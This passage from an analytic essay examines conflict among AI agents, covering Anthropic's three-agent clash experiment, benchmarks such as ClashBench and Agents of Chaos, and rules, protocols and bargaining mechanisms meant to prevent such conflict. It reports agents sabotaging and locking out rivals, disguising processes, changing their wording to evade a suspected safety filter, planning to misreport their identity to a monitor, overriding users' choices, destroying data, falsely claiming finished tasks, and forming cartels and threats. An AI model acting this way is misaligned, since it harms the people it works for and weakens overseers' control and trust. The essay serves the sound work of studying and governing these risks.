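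In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote apologies in the project's files, removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what other agents are trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. A follow-up could show each agent the others' instructions at the start. If these older models still fought, not knowing the other agents' goals could not be the whole cause.

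Seemant Sehgal, who founded the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act (*Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*). The experiment supports him on how the fights began, but it also shows that the set-up does not determine how they end, because the models ended the same clash very differently.

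### Lockouts before truces

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic counted a run as a truce even if one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce, as happened in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away its rivals' access. It recognised that this was very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the software unusable. This reasoning has some merit, since a quick lockout can do less damage than hours of mutual sabotage. But the agent could also have stopped its own work and asked for help, which would have ended its part in the fight without harming anyone.

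Reversing a lockout is better than leaving it permanent, but how much better depends on what happened in the meantime. Restoring an account on a test machine may take seconds, and the lockout may do no lasting damage. If the machine had been running a hospital's appointment system, patients might have missed treatment before the agents restored access. Conflict tests should therefore record how long each agent was locked out and what stopped working during that time.

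### Tournaments that the users did not choose

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the code. The agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted their loss and gave up the tasks their users had set.

This is encouraging in one respect. Powell worried that the loser of a lottery would have a reason to fight after the draw, but these losers kept to the agreement. The tournament also replaced sabotage with a measurement that all the agents could check.

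The agent working in Rust proposed a speed test that it expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that suited it. A fair draw would have given each user a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas this test gave the other two users almost no chance. The agents may still have regarded the procedure as fair.

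Speed may also have been the wrong test. A company might prefer a slower TypeScript program because its staff can maintain it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents made a decision that belonged to their users. The agents could have kept all three versions and asked the users which one to use.

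Testers could report several scores for each run: whether the agents avoided sabotage, whether they reached an agreement, and whether they either followed every user's instructions or asked a person to decide. In an invented example, 118 of 120 runs end in a truce, but 30 of those truces follow a lockout and another 10 abandon a user's instructions without asking. The truce rate is 98%, but only 78 runs, or 65%, pass all three tests.

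### Accidental clashes over shared resources

Agents can also fight without contradictory instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes an unplanned clash. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started them in the same workspace, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

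Many of the agents ended rival processes and tried to protect their own, sometimes by disguising them or setting up decoys. Some did not realize that other agents competing for the same resources were stopping them. They inferred that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, and decided to change their vocabulary.

The agents' assigned goals were compatible, since solving one mathematics problem doesn't prevent another from being solved. They came into conflict because each needed the shared workspace to finish its own job. Giving each agent its own workspace and allowance would probably have prevented the fight without any change to the model. Tests with compatible tasks are worth running because checking the instructions for contradictions would not have revealed this danger.

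Anthropic found the incident by monitoring most of its internal use of the model. It reported one such fight and described fights between agents as rarer than some other kinds of misconduct, which appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). These figures are reassuring about everyday use, but they don't show how often agents fight when they get in each other's way. Suppose a company monitors a million completions, in which agents get in each other's way 100 times and fight once. Fights then occur at a rate of one per million completions, but in 1% of the encounters where one could have started.

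*ClashBench* (2026) tests for this kind of problem. In each case, a user asks an agent to do a task that needs a resource, such as disk space or graphics processor memory, that another task is already using. The benchmark runs these cases in real software environments with three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed the new task and caused the existing one to fail. Some agents explicitly recognised the conflict and went ahead without telling the user.

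An ordinary competence test could score every one of these runs as a success, because the agent did what its user asked. The failure shows up only if someone also checks the task that was already running. *ClashBench* is therefore a good test of whether an agent will make the first hostile move. It measures less of what happens next than Anthropic's experiment, in which the other agents could retaliate or negotiate.

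The 44.5% and Anthropic's 98% measure different things. A *ClashBench* agent fails if it destroys the existing task, whereas a Mythos 5 run could include serious sabotage and still count as a truce. A third benchmark, *CLASHarness* (2026), generates conflicts between agents that operate computers, with a process designed to make the cases controllable and the results verifiable. Such tools could make it easier to vary one feature of a clash at a time.

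### Tests with real tools and people

*Agents of Chaos* studied a messier setting than laboratory tests, which usually have tidy instructions and a clear end. In February 2026, its researchers gave six agents long-term memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Some had administrator rights, and all could change their own operating instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters are public, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

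Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. They impersonated people, tried to exhaust the agents' resources and hid instructions in material the agents would read. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, destroyed data and spread unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

One case shows how an agent can mishandle a clash between two people's interests. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After further pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. The reset left the owner with an agent that had no working email, and the agent had not properly checked that the secret was gone. By taking drastic action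 for one person at another's expense, the agent made the kind of mistake that could start a fight between agents.

The agents' tools and messy social interactions were realistic, but other parts of the setting were less so. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them work on their own. The researchers also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. They did not try to estimate how often failures occur. One documented failure proves that a weakness exists, but the number of failures found in such a study depends heavily on how hard people looked.

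Simulated markets offer a compromise between realism and control. In Vending-Bench Arena, the test that Anderson found in system cards, agents compete in business. Some Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training meant to make the models better at business and harder for hostile agents to exploit. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Even if such a test predicts real markets poorly, developers can run it before and after a change in training to check for unwanted side effects.

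### What 120 runs can establish

If 118 of 120 runs end in a truce, the observed rate is 98.3%, but another 120 runs would probably give a slightly different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is to add and subtract about two standard errors, which here gives a range from 96% to 100.6%. A rate above 100% is impossible, and this method is unreliable when nearly all runs end the same way.

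The Wilson interval avoids the problem. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ [1 + *z*²/*n*]

Agents reached a truce in 118 of 120 runs. The confidence interval for the truce rate is 94.1% to 99.5%, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%.

These differences matter when agents meet often. At a 2% failure rate, a million clashes would produce 20,000 failures, and the ends of the interval give a range of about 5,000 to 59,000. These figures assume that the million clashes resemble the test, which is a much larger assumption than any in the formula.

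Even a perfect score would not rule out failures. If a test produces no failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is 2.5% after 120 runs. To show that failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 clashes, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At up to four hours each, these would take up to 120,000 hours of running time, although many could run at once. Testers could save time by starting each run at the dangerous moment, for example just after an agent finds that somebody has deleted its work.

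The number of runs needed to compare two models depends on how much their truce rates differ. With 120 runs each, a tester can easily distinguish a model that reaches a truce 98% of the time from one that does so half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 98% and 95%, the tester would need nearly 600 runs per model. If a developer reports a small improvement after 120 runs, it may be due to chance.

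A tester also learns less about conflict in general by repeating one scenario than by testing many. Suppose a tester runs 12 scenarios ten times each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. To allow for this, statisticians divide the 120 runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the runs provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Anthropic's 120 runs per model all used the same basic clash, so they measure that clash fairly well but hardly measure others.

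### Applying the results outside the test

Anthropic's researchers created the contradiction between the tasks, so the experiment can show how agents behave once they clash, but not how often they will. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* adds that the agents had administrator rights, and that contradictory tasks and such wide powers rarely occur together in normal use. But Anthropic says behaviour seen in a real deployment inspired the experiment, and the accident in the shared workspace shows that an unplanned clash is possible.

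Forecasting harm requires three numbers: how many encounters agents have, what share involve a serious clash, and what share of those clashes end badly. A billion encounters a year, with a serious clash in one in 1,000, would produce the million clashes and 20,000 failures calculated above. If only one encounter in 100,000 involved a serious clash, there would be 200 failures. Anthropic's experiment helps to estimate only the last number. Companies could help to estimate the other two by recording how often their agents compete for the same file, account or machine, even when nothing goes wrong.

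Using three copies of one model creates another difficulty, because copies can make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate adopted the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. That result is evidence against the idea that near-identical agents will cooperate just because they expect their copies to choose as they do.

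Groups of different models might do better or worse than groups of copies. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so one stubborn agent can prevent it. If 10% of deployed agents never agreed to a truce, a random group of three would have about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of including at least one of them. A model that makes peace in 98% of disputes with its own copies could therefore do much worse in a mixed group. But different models might also be less likely to make the same mistake at once. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, but its results don't show whether that would mean less fighting.

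Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. The Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. When researchers altered its internal activity to reduce this suspicion, its behaviour did not change dramatically. This is somewhat reassuring, but they did not run the check on the three-agent clash. A more direct check would compare how models behave in staged disputes with how they behave in disputes that monitoring finds in ordinary use.

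Anthropic designed the experiment, ran it on its own models and decided how to classify the results. It published much that reflects badly on those models, so it probably wasn't deliberately trying to flatter them. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because Anthropic released neither a formal paper nor the code. Independent testers would need the agents' instructions and permissions, the logs and the rules for deciding when a truce had occurred. They should also test models from several developers in the same disputes.

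Even if each of the six design choices had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations, and testing each one 120 times would take 7,680 runs per model. Starting from one standard set-up and changing one choice at a time would take only 840. This smaller design would miss some combined effects, such as administrator rights being much more dangerous when agents cannot talk, so testers should use some of the runs they save to test the combinations that worry them most.

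## Writing rules for how agents treat one another

A clear rule about who could change the server would have prevented the dispute in Anthropic's three-agent experiment. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) describe such rules as limits on the actions an agent may consider. Their paper, *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It concerns the software that runs telephone and data networks, where automated functions have long competed for the same equipment. Janz and colleagues warn that no set of rules covers every situation. Agents may also break rules that nobody enforces, so a rule is of little use unless breaches can be detected.

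### Ownership and priority

An ownership rule specifies who may change a file, account or machine. A priority rule determines who goes first when several parties have a right to use it.

Some instructions can't be followed together. Janz and colleagues give the example of a mobile network in which one instruction requires a cell's data rate to stay below 5 megabits per second and another requires it to exceed 8. No division of the equipment satisfies both, so someone has to refuse one instruction, send it back to whoever gave it, or rank the two.

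Ownership can leave a resource idle while its owner is busy elsewhere. Priority can keep low-ranked users waiting indefinitely, and it gives every principal a reason to call its own work urgent. Janz and colleagues consider central ranking dependable and easy to follow, but don't think it works for large numbers of agents with conflicting preferences.

A breach of ownership is easy to detect because the system log records a change by an account that had no right to make it. A false claim of urgency is harder to prove and may show up only as a pattern, such as one company marking nearly all its jobs urgent.

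### Quotas and the problem of copies

A quota limits how much of a shared resource each party can use. Anthropic showed why one might be necessary when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

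This can happen without any hostility. Suppose ten companies have one agent each, the system can accept 120 jobs, and every request has the same chance of success. If all the agents send requests at the same rate, each company gets 12 jobs on average. If one agent doubles its rate, its company gets about 22. If the other agents then double their rates too, every company is back to 12 jobs and the system has twice as many requests to handle. As long as agents lose nothing by sending requests, each does better by sending more, whatever the others do.

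Now suppose the system ignores everything after an agent's first 24 requests. The ten agents send at most 240 requests between them, and each company still gets 12 jobs. A faster program no longer helps, so an agent does best to use its requests for the jobs its principal values most. If the extra requests were using up bandwidth, the limit would also leave room for more jobs.

The limit fails if a company can run more agents, because each copy gets another 24 requests. If one company runs *k* copies and the other nine run one agent each, it gets *k*/(*k* + 9) of the places.

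| Agents run by the first company | Jobs for the first company | Jobs for each other company |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 66 | 6 |
| 91 | 109 | 1 |

The other companies will want to make copies too. If all ten run 11 agents each, every company gets 12 jobs again, but the system receives 2,640 requests instead of 240.

Attaching the quota to the principal removes this incentive. A company with 11 agents then shares 24 requests among them and gets 12 jobs, the same as it would with one agent. For this to work, the system must be able to link each agent to its company, which is one use for agent identifiers. It must also detect when several companies are really one.

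Quotas can waste capacity. If only four of the ten companies have work on a given day, they can send only 96 requests in total, so at least 24 places stay empty however many jobs they have. Charging for each request avoids this, and copying doesn't evade the charge because every copy pays. But the places then go to whoever can pay most. Janz and colleagues think prices work well for contests over resources but badly when the parties disagree about what to achieve, as Anthropic's three agents did about the programming language.

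A system can count requests and reject the 25th, so simple breaches rarely succeed. A company that hides its ownership of extra agents is harder to catch, though shared payment details or identical behaviour may reveal the common owner.

### Disclosing identity and purpose

Anthropic's three agents mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. Requiring agents to disclose whom they work for and what they are trying to do could prevent such mistakes, and would let a victim know whom to contact.

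Disclosure can weaken a principal's bargaining position. A buyer will probably pay more for a part if its agent reveals that the buyer needs it by Friday. The duty to disclose should therefore cover the agent's task and who its principal is, but not the deadline or the most the principal will pay. Even the principal's name can be sensitive, for example when a company is quietly buying land for a new factory.

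A false disclosure may be harder to spot than a missing one. In one run of the three-agent experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust server identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. A checker that relied on the server's own report would have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of breach, a checker has to compare what an agent declares with what it is running.

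### Damage and threats

A ban on damaging other agents' work would cover most of what Anthropic's agents did to one another. It needs careful wording, because agents that share a codebase change one another's work all the time. A workable version might forbid agents from deleting files, stopping programs or disabling accounts they don't own unless the owner agrees.

Such a ban can do harm in an emergency. If another agent's faulty program is filling the disk, an agent that isn't allowed to stop it could have to let the whole system fail. The rule could make an exception for emergencies if the agent pauses the program instead of deleting it and tells the owner at once.

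Stopped programs and disabled accounts leave traces in system logs, but the traces may not show who was responsible. One Opus 4.8 agent killed its rivals' programs with a script that it had given a harmless name and disguised as a system health monitor. Other damage is hard to detect because neither agent touches the other's work. In an example from Janz and colleagues, one function tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere undoes the improvement, which no one would notice without measuring the coverage.

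Limits on threats are harder to write because they must forbid extortion but allow normal bargaining. A rule could let agents threaten to withhold what they are free to withhold, such as their business, but forbid threats to cause harm. A buyer could then threaten to go elsewhere unless the price falls, but not to flood the seller's website. The line is less clear when others depend on whoever is making the threat, as when a hospital's only data provider threatens not to renew a contract.

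A ban on all binding commitments would go too far. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can help an agent defend itself as well as coerce others, because it can bind itself never to give in to threats. A narrower rule would forbid automatic retaliation that no person can cancel. This would make accidents less likely, but would also weaken deterrence if rivals expected the person to back down.

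Explicit threats will appear in message logs, but a hint may be enough to frighten the other side. A program set to retaliate automatically might send no message, so an inspector would have to find it in the agent's code before anything triggered it.

### Stopping to ask a person

A duty to stop and ask helps in cases that the other rules do not cover. Anthropic observes that even an order to buy new shoes has unstated limits on size, budget and timing, which an agent that takes the order literally may ignore. When two agents' instructions conflict, the people who gave them may see at once that one is a mistake.

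The main drawback is the time it would take people. If agents had a million clashes a year and a person spent five minutes on each, the total would be about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people.

A rival can also exploit the duty by carrying on after the other agent stops, so that the agent that obeyed the rule loses. It would be safer to freeze both agents' access to the disputed file or account until the people responsible have answered. A time limit would keep agents from asking questions just to cause delay. If the agents have different principals, both principals need to answer, since neither can give up the other's claim.

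An agent breaks this rule when it notices a clash and carries on. Its recorded reasoning may show that it noticed, as it did for some agents in the *ClashBench* tests, but there may be no such record. The rule should therefore specify an event that others can observe, such as the second time in ten minutes that someone reverses the same change.

### Sound rules that don't fit together

A rule can be sensible on its own and still fail when agents following it meet agents following a different one. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in an early driving experiment with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Copies tuned to opposite national conventions usually failed to clear a path for an ambulance.

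Either convention works if every driver follows it. The result is a poor guide to how often current agents would fail, but more capable models that strictly obeyed these two conventions would still be incompatible. The remedy is to agree in advance which convention applies in each place, because drivers who meet for the first time may have no chance to discuss it.

Rules for bargaining can be incompatible too. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine a creator's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a customer's agent that walks away after two. They never make a deal, even if the discounted price would suit both. Publishing the creator's rule would not help for long, since every customer would learn to refuse three times.

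Janz and colleagues describe a clash among four automated functions, each working correctly. A network operator adds capacity to one service. A radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second, but a function that manages data routes needs seconds or minutes to adjust. Meanwhile, another function is already admitting users under the new, higher limit. Until all the adjustments are complete, the neighbouring service is too slow for some of its users. Checking each request individually would have found no fault, because the harm comes from the timing.

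Checking rules in pairs could miss a problem like this, which depends on three functions acting at once. A set of 20 rules contains 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. Janz and colleagues recommend first testing proposed actions in a simulation of the network. If a clash still occurs, the system should return to its last working settings and alert an operator.

### Exact limits and general standards

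A rule may set an exact limit, such as 24 requests, or a general standard, such as a duty not to interfere unreasonably with other agents. Exact limits suit actions that are frequent and easy to count. Nobody could judge 2.4 million requests one by one, but a simple counter can enforce a quota. However, an agent can obey an exact limit and still defeat its purpose. For example, a company allowed 24 requests might pack a hundred jobs into each one.

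A general standard would cover that trick, but someone has to interpret it, and agents may do so in their own favour. The agent working in Rust, for example, decided that a speed test it expected to win was a principled way to settle the dispute. Agents can also disagree honestly about what is reasonable, which can lead to new disputes. General standards are therefore most useful for rare and serious acts, where people have time to look at each case. They can also back up exact limits. A quota might come with a general ban on evading it, which people would apply only when usage looked suspicious.

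### Written rules and norms that agents develop

Designers can write rules in advance or let agents develop norms by dealing with one another. Written rules are in place before agents first meet, and the people they affect can read them and object. But writing down how agents should work together doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it told some groups which teams to form and gave others a chief executive to assign the work. Neither made much difference, and the games were bad in all cases. These agents shared a goal, so the result is only weak evidence about rules for rivals.

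Norms that agents develop themselves may suit local conditions better. According to Hammond and colleagues, Köster and others found in 2020 that learning agents could establish conventions and switch between them, sometimes in ways that hindered their own goals. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice might prevent failures like the flood of job requests. It adds that whether this worked would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how willing the underlying model was to collaborate.

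Other evidence is less encouraging. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models manage a fishing lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Current models may do better, but the result suggests that good norms may not appear before the resource runs out.

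Agents can also develop norms that suit them and hurt everyone else. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. So it would be unwise to adopt a norm just because all the agents accept it. Agents could propose rules based on their experience, but people, including those outside the group, should be able to reject them.

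### The comparison with ships

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agents to ships, which need navigation rules, tracking systems and ways to avoid collisions. The comparison works well for rules about who gives way. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, when two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right normally gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. Both captains can see which role they have without negotiating. Agents that want the same file could follow an equally simple rule, under which the second to ask waits and the first must finish within a minute.

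The regulations also combine exact rules with general standards. Two powered ships that meet head-on must each turn to starboard, but the regulations require only a "safe speed" and give no figure. They allow captains to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

The comparison with navigation rules fails where agents gain from one another's losses. Two captains on a collision course both want to avoid a crash, so each has a strong reason to follow the rules even if nobody is watching. An agent that locks a rival out of a server may get what its principal asked for. Navigation rules are therefore a better model for accidental clashes than for sabotage or threats.

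Ships are also easier to observe than agents and harder to multiply. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz note that a tracking system lets others follow a ship's location, speed, ownership and past routes. Other crews can check its position by radar or by eye, but there is no equivalent way to check an agent's stated purpose. A company can easily create 90 more agents in a minute to get more than its share of a resource, which a shipping company cannot do with ships in a harbour. Captains usually have minutes to react, while agents may finish a dispute before anyone notices it. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz accept that the sea is the simpler setting.

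### What Agent2Agent specifies

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages before they can apply common rules. Agent2Agent (A2A) is one of the main standards for this. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that promotes open standards for agents. A2A standardises the task, the messages about it, the finished product and an "agent card" that describes each agent. The Agentic AI Foundation says agents do not see one another's memory, tools or plans.

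The card partly meets the need for disclosure. Google Cloud's technical reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* marks an agent's name and description as required, but not its provider. Even when the provider is listed, it may be a different company from the principal. Version 1.0 introduced signed cards, which make it harder to impersonate an agent (*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026), but a signature does not prove that the description is true.

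A2A also gives agents a way to pause. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists a state for tasks that need more input from the user, which an agent could use to stop and ask. Other states show that a task has failed, finished, been cancelled or been rejected by an agent. None of these states indicates that the two sides disagree about whether the work was satisfactory.

Agents can argue in A2A messages, but the specification does not itself define negotiation or conflict resolution (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026). *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, argues that A2A assumes a lead agent that assigns the work and resolves any ambiguity. This suits a single company, but when two companies' lead agents disagree, neither has authority over the other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the parties need separate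 arrangements to give their agents meaningful legal authority.

Developers can add rules through extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official examples, including timestamps and traceability, and finds that none addresses governance. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes separate protocols for payments and commerce that use the same extension model, so developers could presumably add a dispute procedure the same way.

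*ADRP* (2026), another draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a process for resolving disputes over purchases that agents make. The parties would sign an arbitration agreement in advance. Software would resolve disputes about cryptographic records, while disputes about meaning, such as whether a delivery matched the order, would go to arbitration. An agent could flag a problem, but only its principal could file a claim.

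## Helping agents settle disputes and keep agreements

Agents may be able to settle a dispute themselves before it reaches an arbitrator. Designers can help by changing agents' dispositions, for example by training them to be less spiteful, or by giving them better ways to share information and make promises, which changes what they can agree on. Designers may need to do both, because a reliable contract doesn't help two agents that would rather hurt each other than gain, and even a fair-minded agent may fail to reach a deal if its rival has no reason to trust it.

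### Training against vengefulness and zero-sum thinking

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many feuds. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers could make agents less vengeful, and less likely to treat every encounter as zero-sum, by changing the human data they learn from or the training process. They think this may be feasible even when nobody can set the agents' goals, for example if rival companies build the agents independently.

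In experiments with much simpler learning agents, researchers improved cooperation by giving the agents a dislike of unequal results. A Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can work. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both betray, while an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each agent gains 1 by betraying, whatever the other does. But if each agent counts half of any gap between the two payoffs as a loss, betraying a cooperator is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Two agents that expect cooperation will then both cooperate. An agent that expects betrayal will still betray, so the agents also need reason to trust each other.

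Rivals could exploit an agent that never retaliates, so it would be better to train agents to retaliate in proportion and stop when the other side stops. Developers also need to train agents against varied opponents. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiating tactics may be disastrously overconfident when the stakes are high.

### Rewarding and shaping cooperation

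Agents can also learn to influence one another by paying others to cooperate, which is called peer incentivisation. Suppose A promises B 1.5 for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. B then does better to cooperate whatever A does, getting 4.5 rather than 4 if A cooperates and 2.5 rather than 2 if A betrays. A gains too, even if B promises nothing in return, because A can betray and keep 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 instead of the 2 from mutual betrayal. If both agents make the promise, both cooperate and the payments cancel out. This all depends on each agent believing that the other will pay.

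Opponent shaping needs no payments. Instead, an agent considers how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. For instance, it can answer each betrayal with another until its opponent learns that betrayal isn't worthwhile. An agent could also use shaping to teach a weaker agent to accept bad deals. Shaping works only if the opponent learns from the encounter. Companies usually deploy language models with fixed parameters, so a rival can influence only the text the model is currently working from and any notes it has stored.

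Researchers had hardly tried these methods on language models when Hammond and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2025. Later results show that training can at least change how a language model behaves in a dispute. In the business simulation, the threats and cartels disappeared when Anthropic changed the training. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to respond to an unfamiliar kind of threat the same way it responded to an ordinary one. Neither result shows that language-model agents from different companies can learn to reward or shape each other's cooperation.

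### Cooperation between copies

An agent may not need a reward to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each knows the other is a copy. One copy could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so cooperating will probably give it a payoff of 3 and betraying only 2. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983. The general theory behind it is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome.

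The copies don't have to match perfectly. If they make the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and betraying is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better if *q* is above 75%.

Critics reply that neither copy can cause the other to cooperate. Betrayal brings 1 more whatever the other copy does, so a copy loses 1 by cooperating. Defenders answer that copies that accept this reasoning get 2 each, while superrational copies get 3. Decision theorists still disagree, but developers don't need to settle the question to test how their models behave.

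The copies in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma made linked choices, but the link led them all to betray one another at once, which is worse for them than all cooperating. Agents benefit from the link only if they take it into account, and copies that all ignore it will all betray. Anthropic describes the game in one sentence and does not say whether the agents knew they were copies. A useful follow-up would tell some groups that they are copies and leave others uninformed.

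Agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves would also need to recognise them. Suppose an agent faces either a true copy, which always matches its choice, or an impostor, which always betrays. With the same payoffs, the agent should cooperate only if it thinks a true copy is more likely than an impostor. Cooperation between true copies may still harm others. For example, copies that work for rival shops could use superrational reasoning to keep prices high without communicating.

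### Mediators, arbitrators and escrow

A party may be willing to tell a mediator the limits that it hides from its rival. In the dispute over computing time, A would accept 50 or more and B would concede up to 70. If both tell a mediator the truth, it can propose a split such as 62 to 38 without revealing either limit. An AI mediator might be easier to confide in than a person because, as Hammond and colleagues note, an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. Either side can still exaggerate. If A claims to need 66 and B claims to concede no more than 64, the mediator finds no overlap and the agents fight.

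An arbitrator makes a decision that the parties have agreed in advance to accept. This can work between parties that distrust each other if somebody can enforce the decision against the loser. An arbitrator may also be able to check private information, such as logs that the parties would not show each other. But if arbitrators always split the difference, both sides have a reason to make extreme demands. Some human arbitration avoids this by requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer unchanged, so an unreasonable offer is likely to lose.

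Agents that don't trust each other can use escrow, in which a third party holds money or goods until both sides have done what they promised. Escrow could prevent the fight in the earlier two-day example, where B attacked because it could not rely on A to hand over 15 units the next day. If A deposits something worth 15 units with a neutral party today, B can safely accept the deal. This works only if A has something to deposit and both trust the party holding it.

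### Reputation

Reputation discourages betrayal by putting future business at risk. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that betrays a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately. If the partner responds by betraying in every later round, the agent loses 1 point in each of them. Betrayal then brings no expected gain as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

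This fails if the betrayer can return under a new name. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and nobody who remembers them. Hammond and colleagues recommend unique agent identifiers, which would let others keep a record of each agent. A company could still retire an agent with a bad record, so it would be safer to attach the record to the company as well. Somebody also has to monitor the agents without exposing their principals' business. Cryptography may help with part of this, for example by letting a company prove which model it ran.

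Extortionists can use reputation too, because victims are more likely to give in to someone known for carrying out threats. Hammond and colleagues think this reputation will often be harder to build, since the extortionist has to accept the losses from carrying out those threats and escape punishment.

### Conditional commitments and readable code

Agents that can read each other's instructions may not need a track record to cooperate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an instruction that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate if the other side's instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. If both principals use it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one principal changes its instruction in order to cheat, the other's agent will notice and defect, and the cheating principal will get 2.

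Agents can resolve distrust completely by showing each other their instructions, provided they must follow them. However, a test that requires identical instructions would reject two that differ by a comma, even if they meant the same thing. The method is also difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody can read its billions of parameters as they would a contract. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing what the parties did. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce such promises without anyone looking inside the agent.

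Readable code can also help with private information, if it shows what an agent would accept. But transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out. The centre researches how to prevent severe conflict between AI systems.

### Safe Pareto improvements

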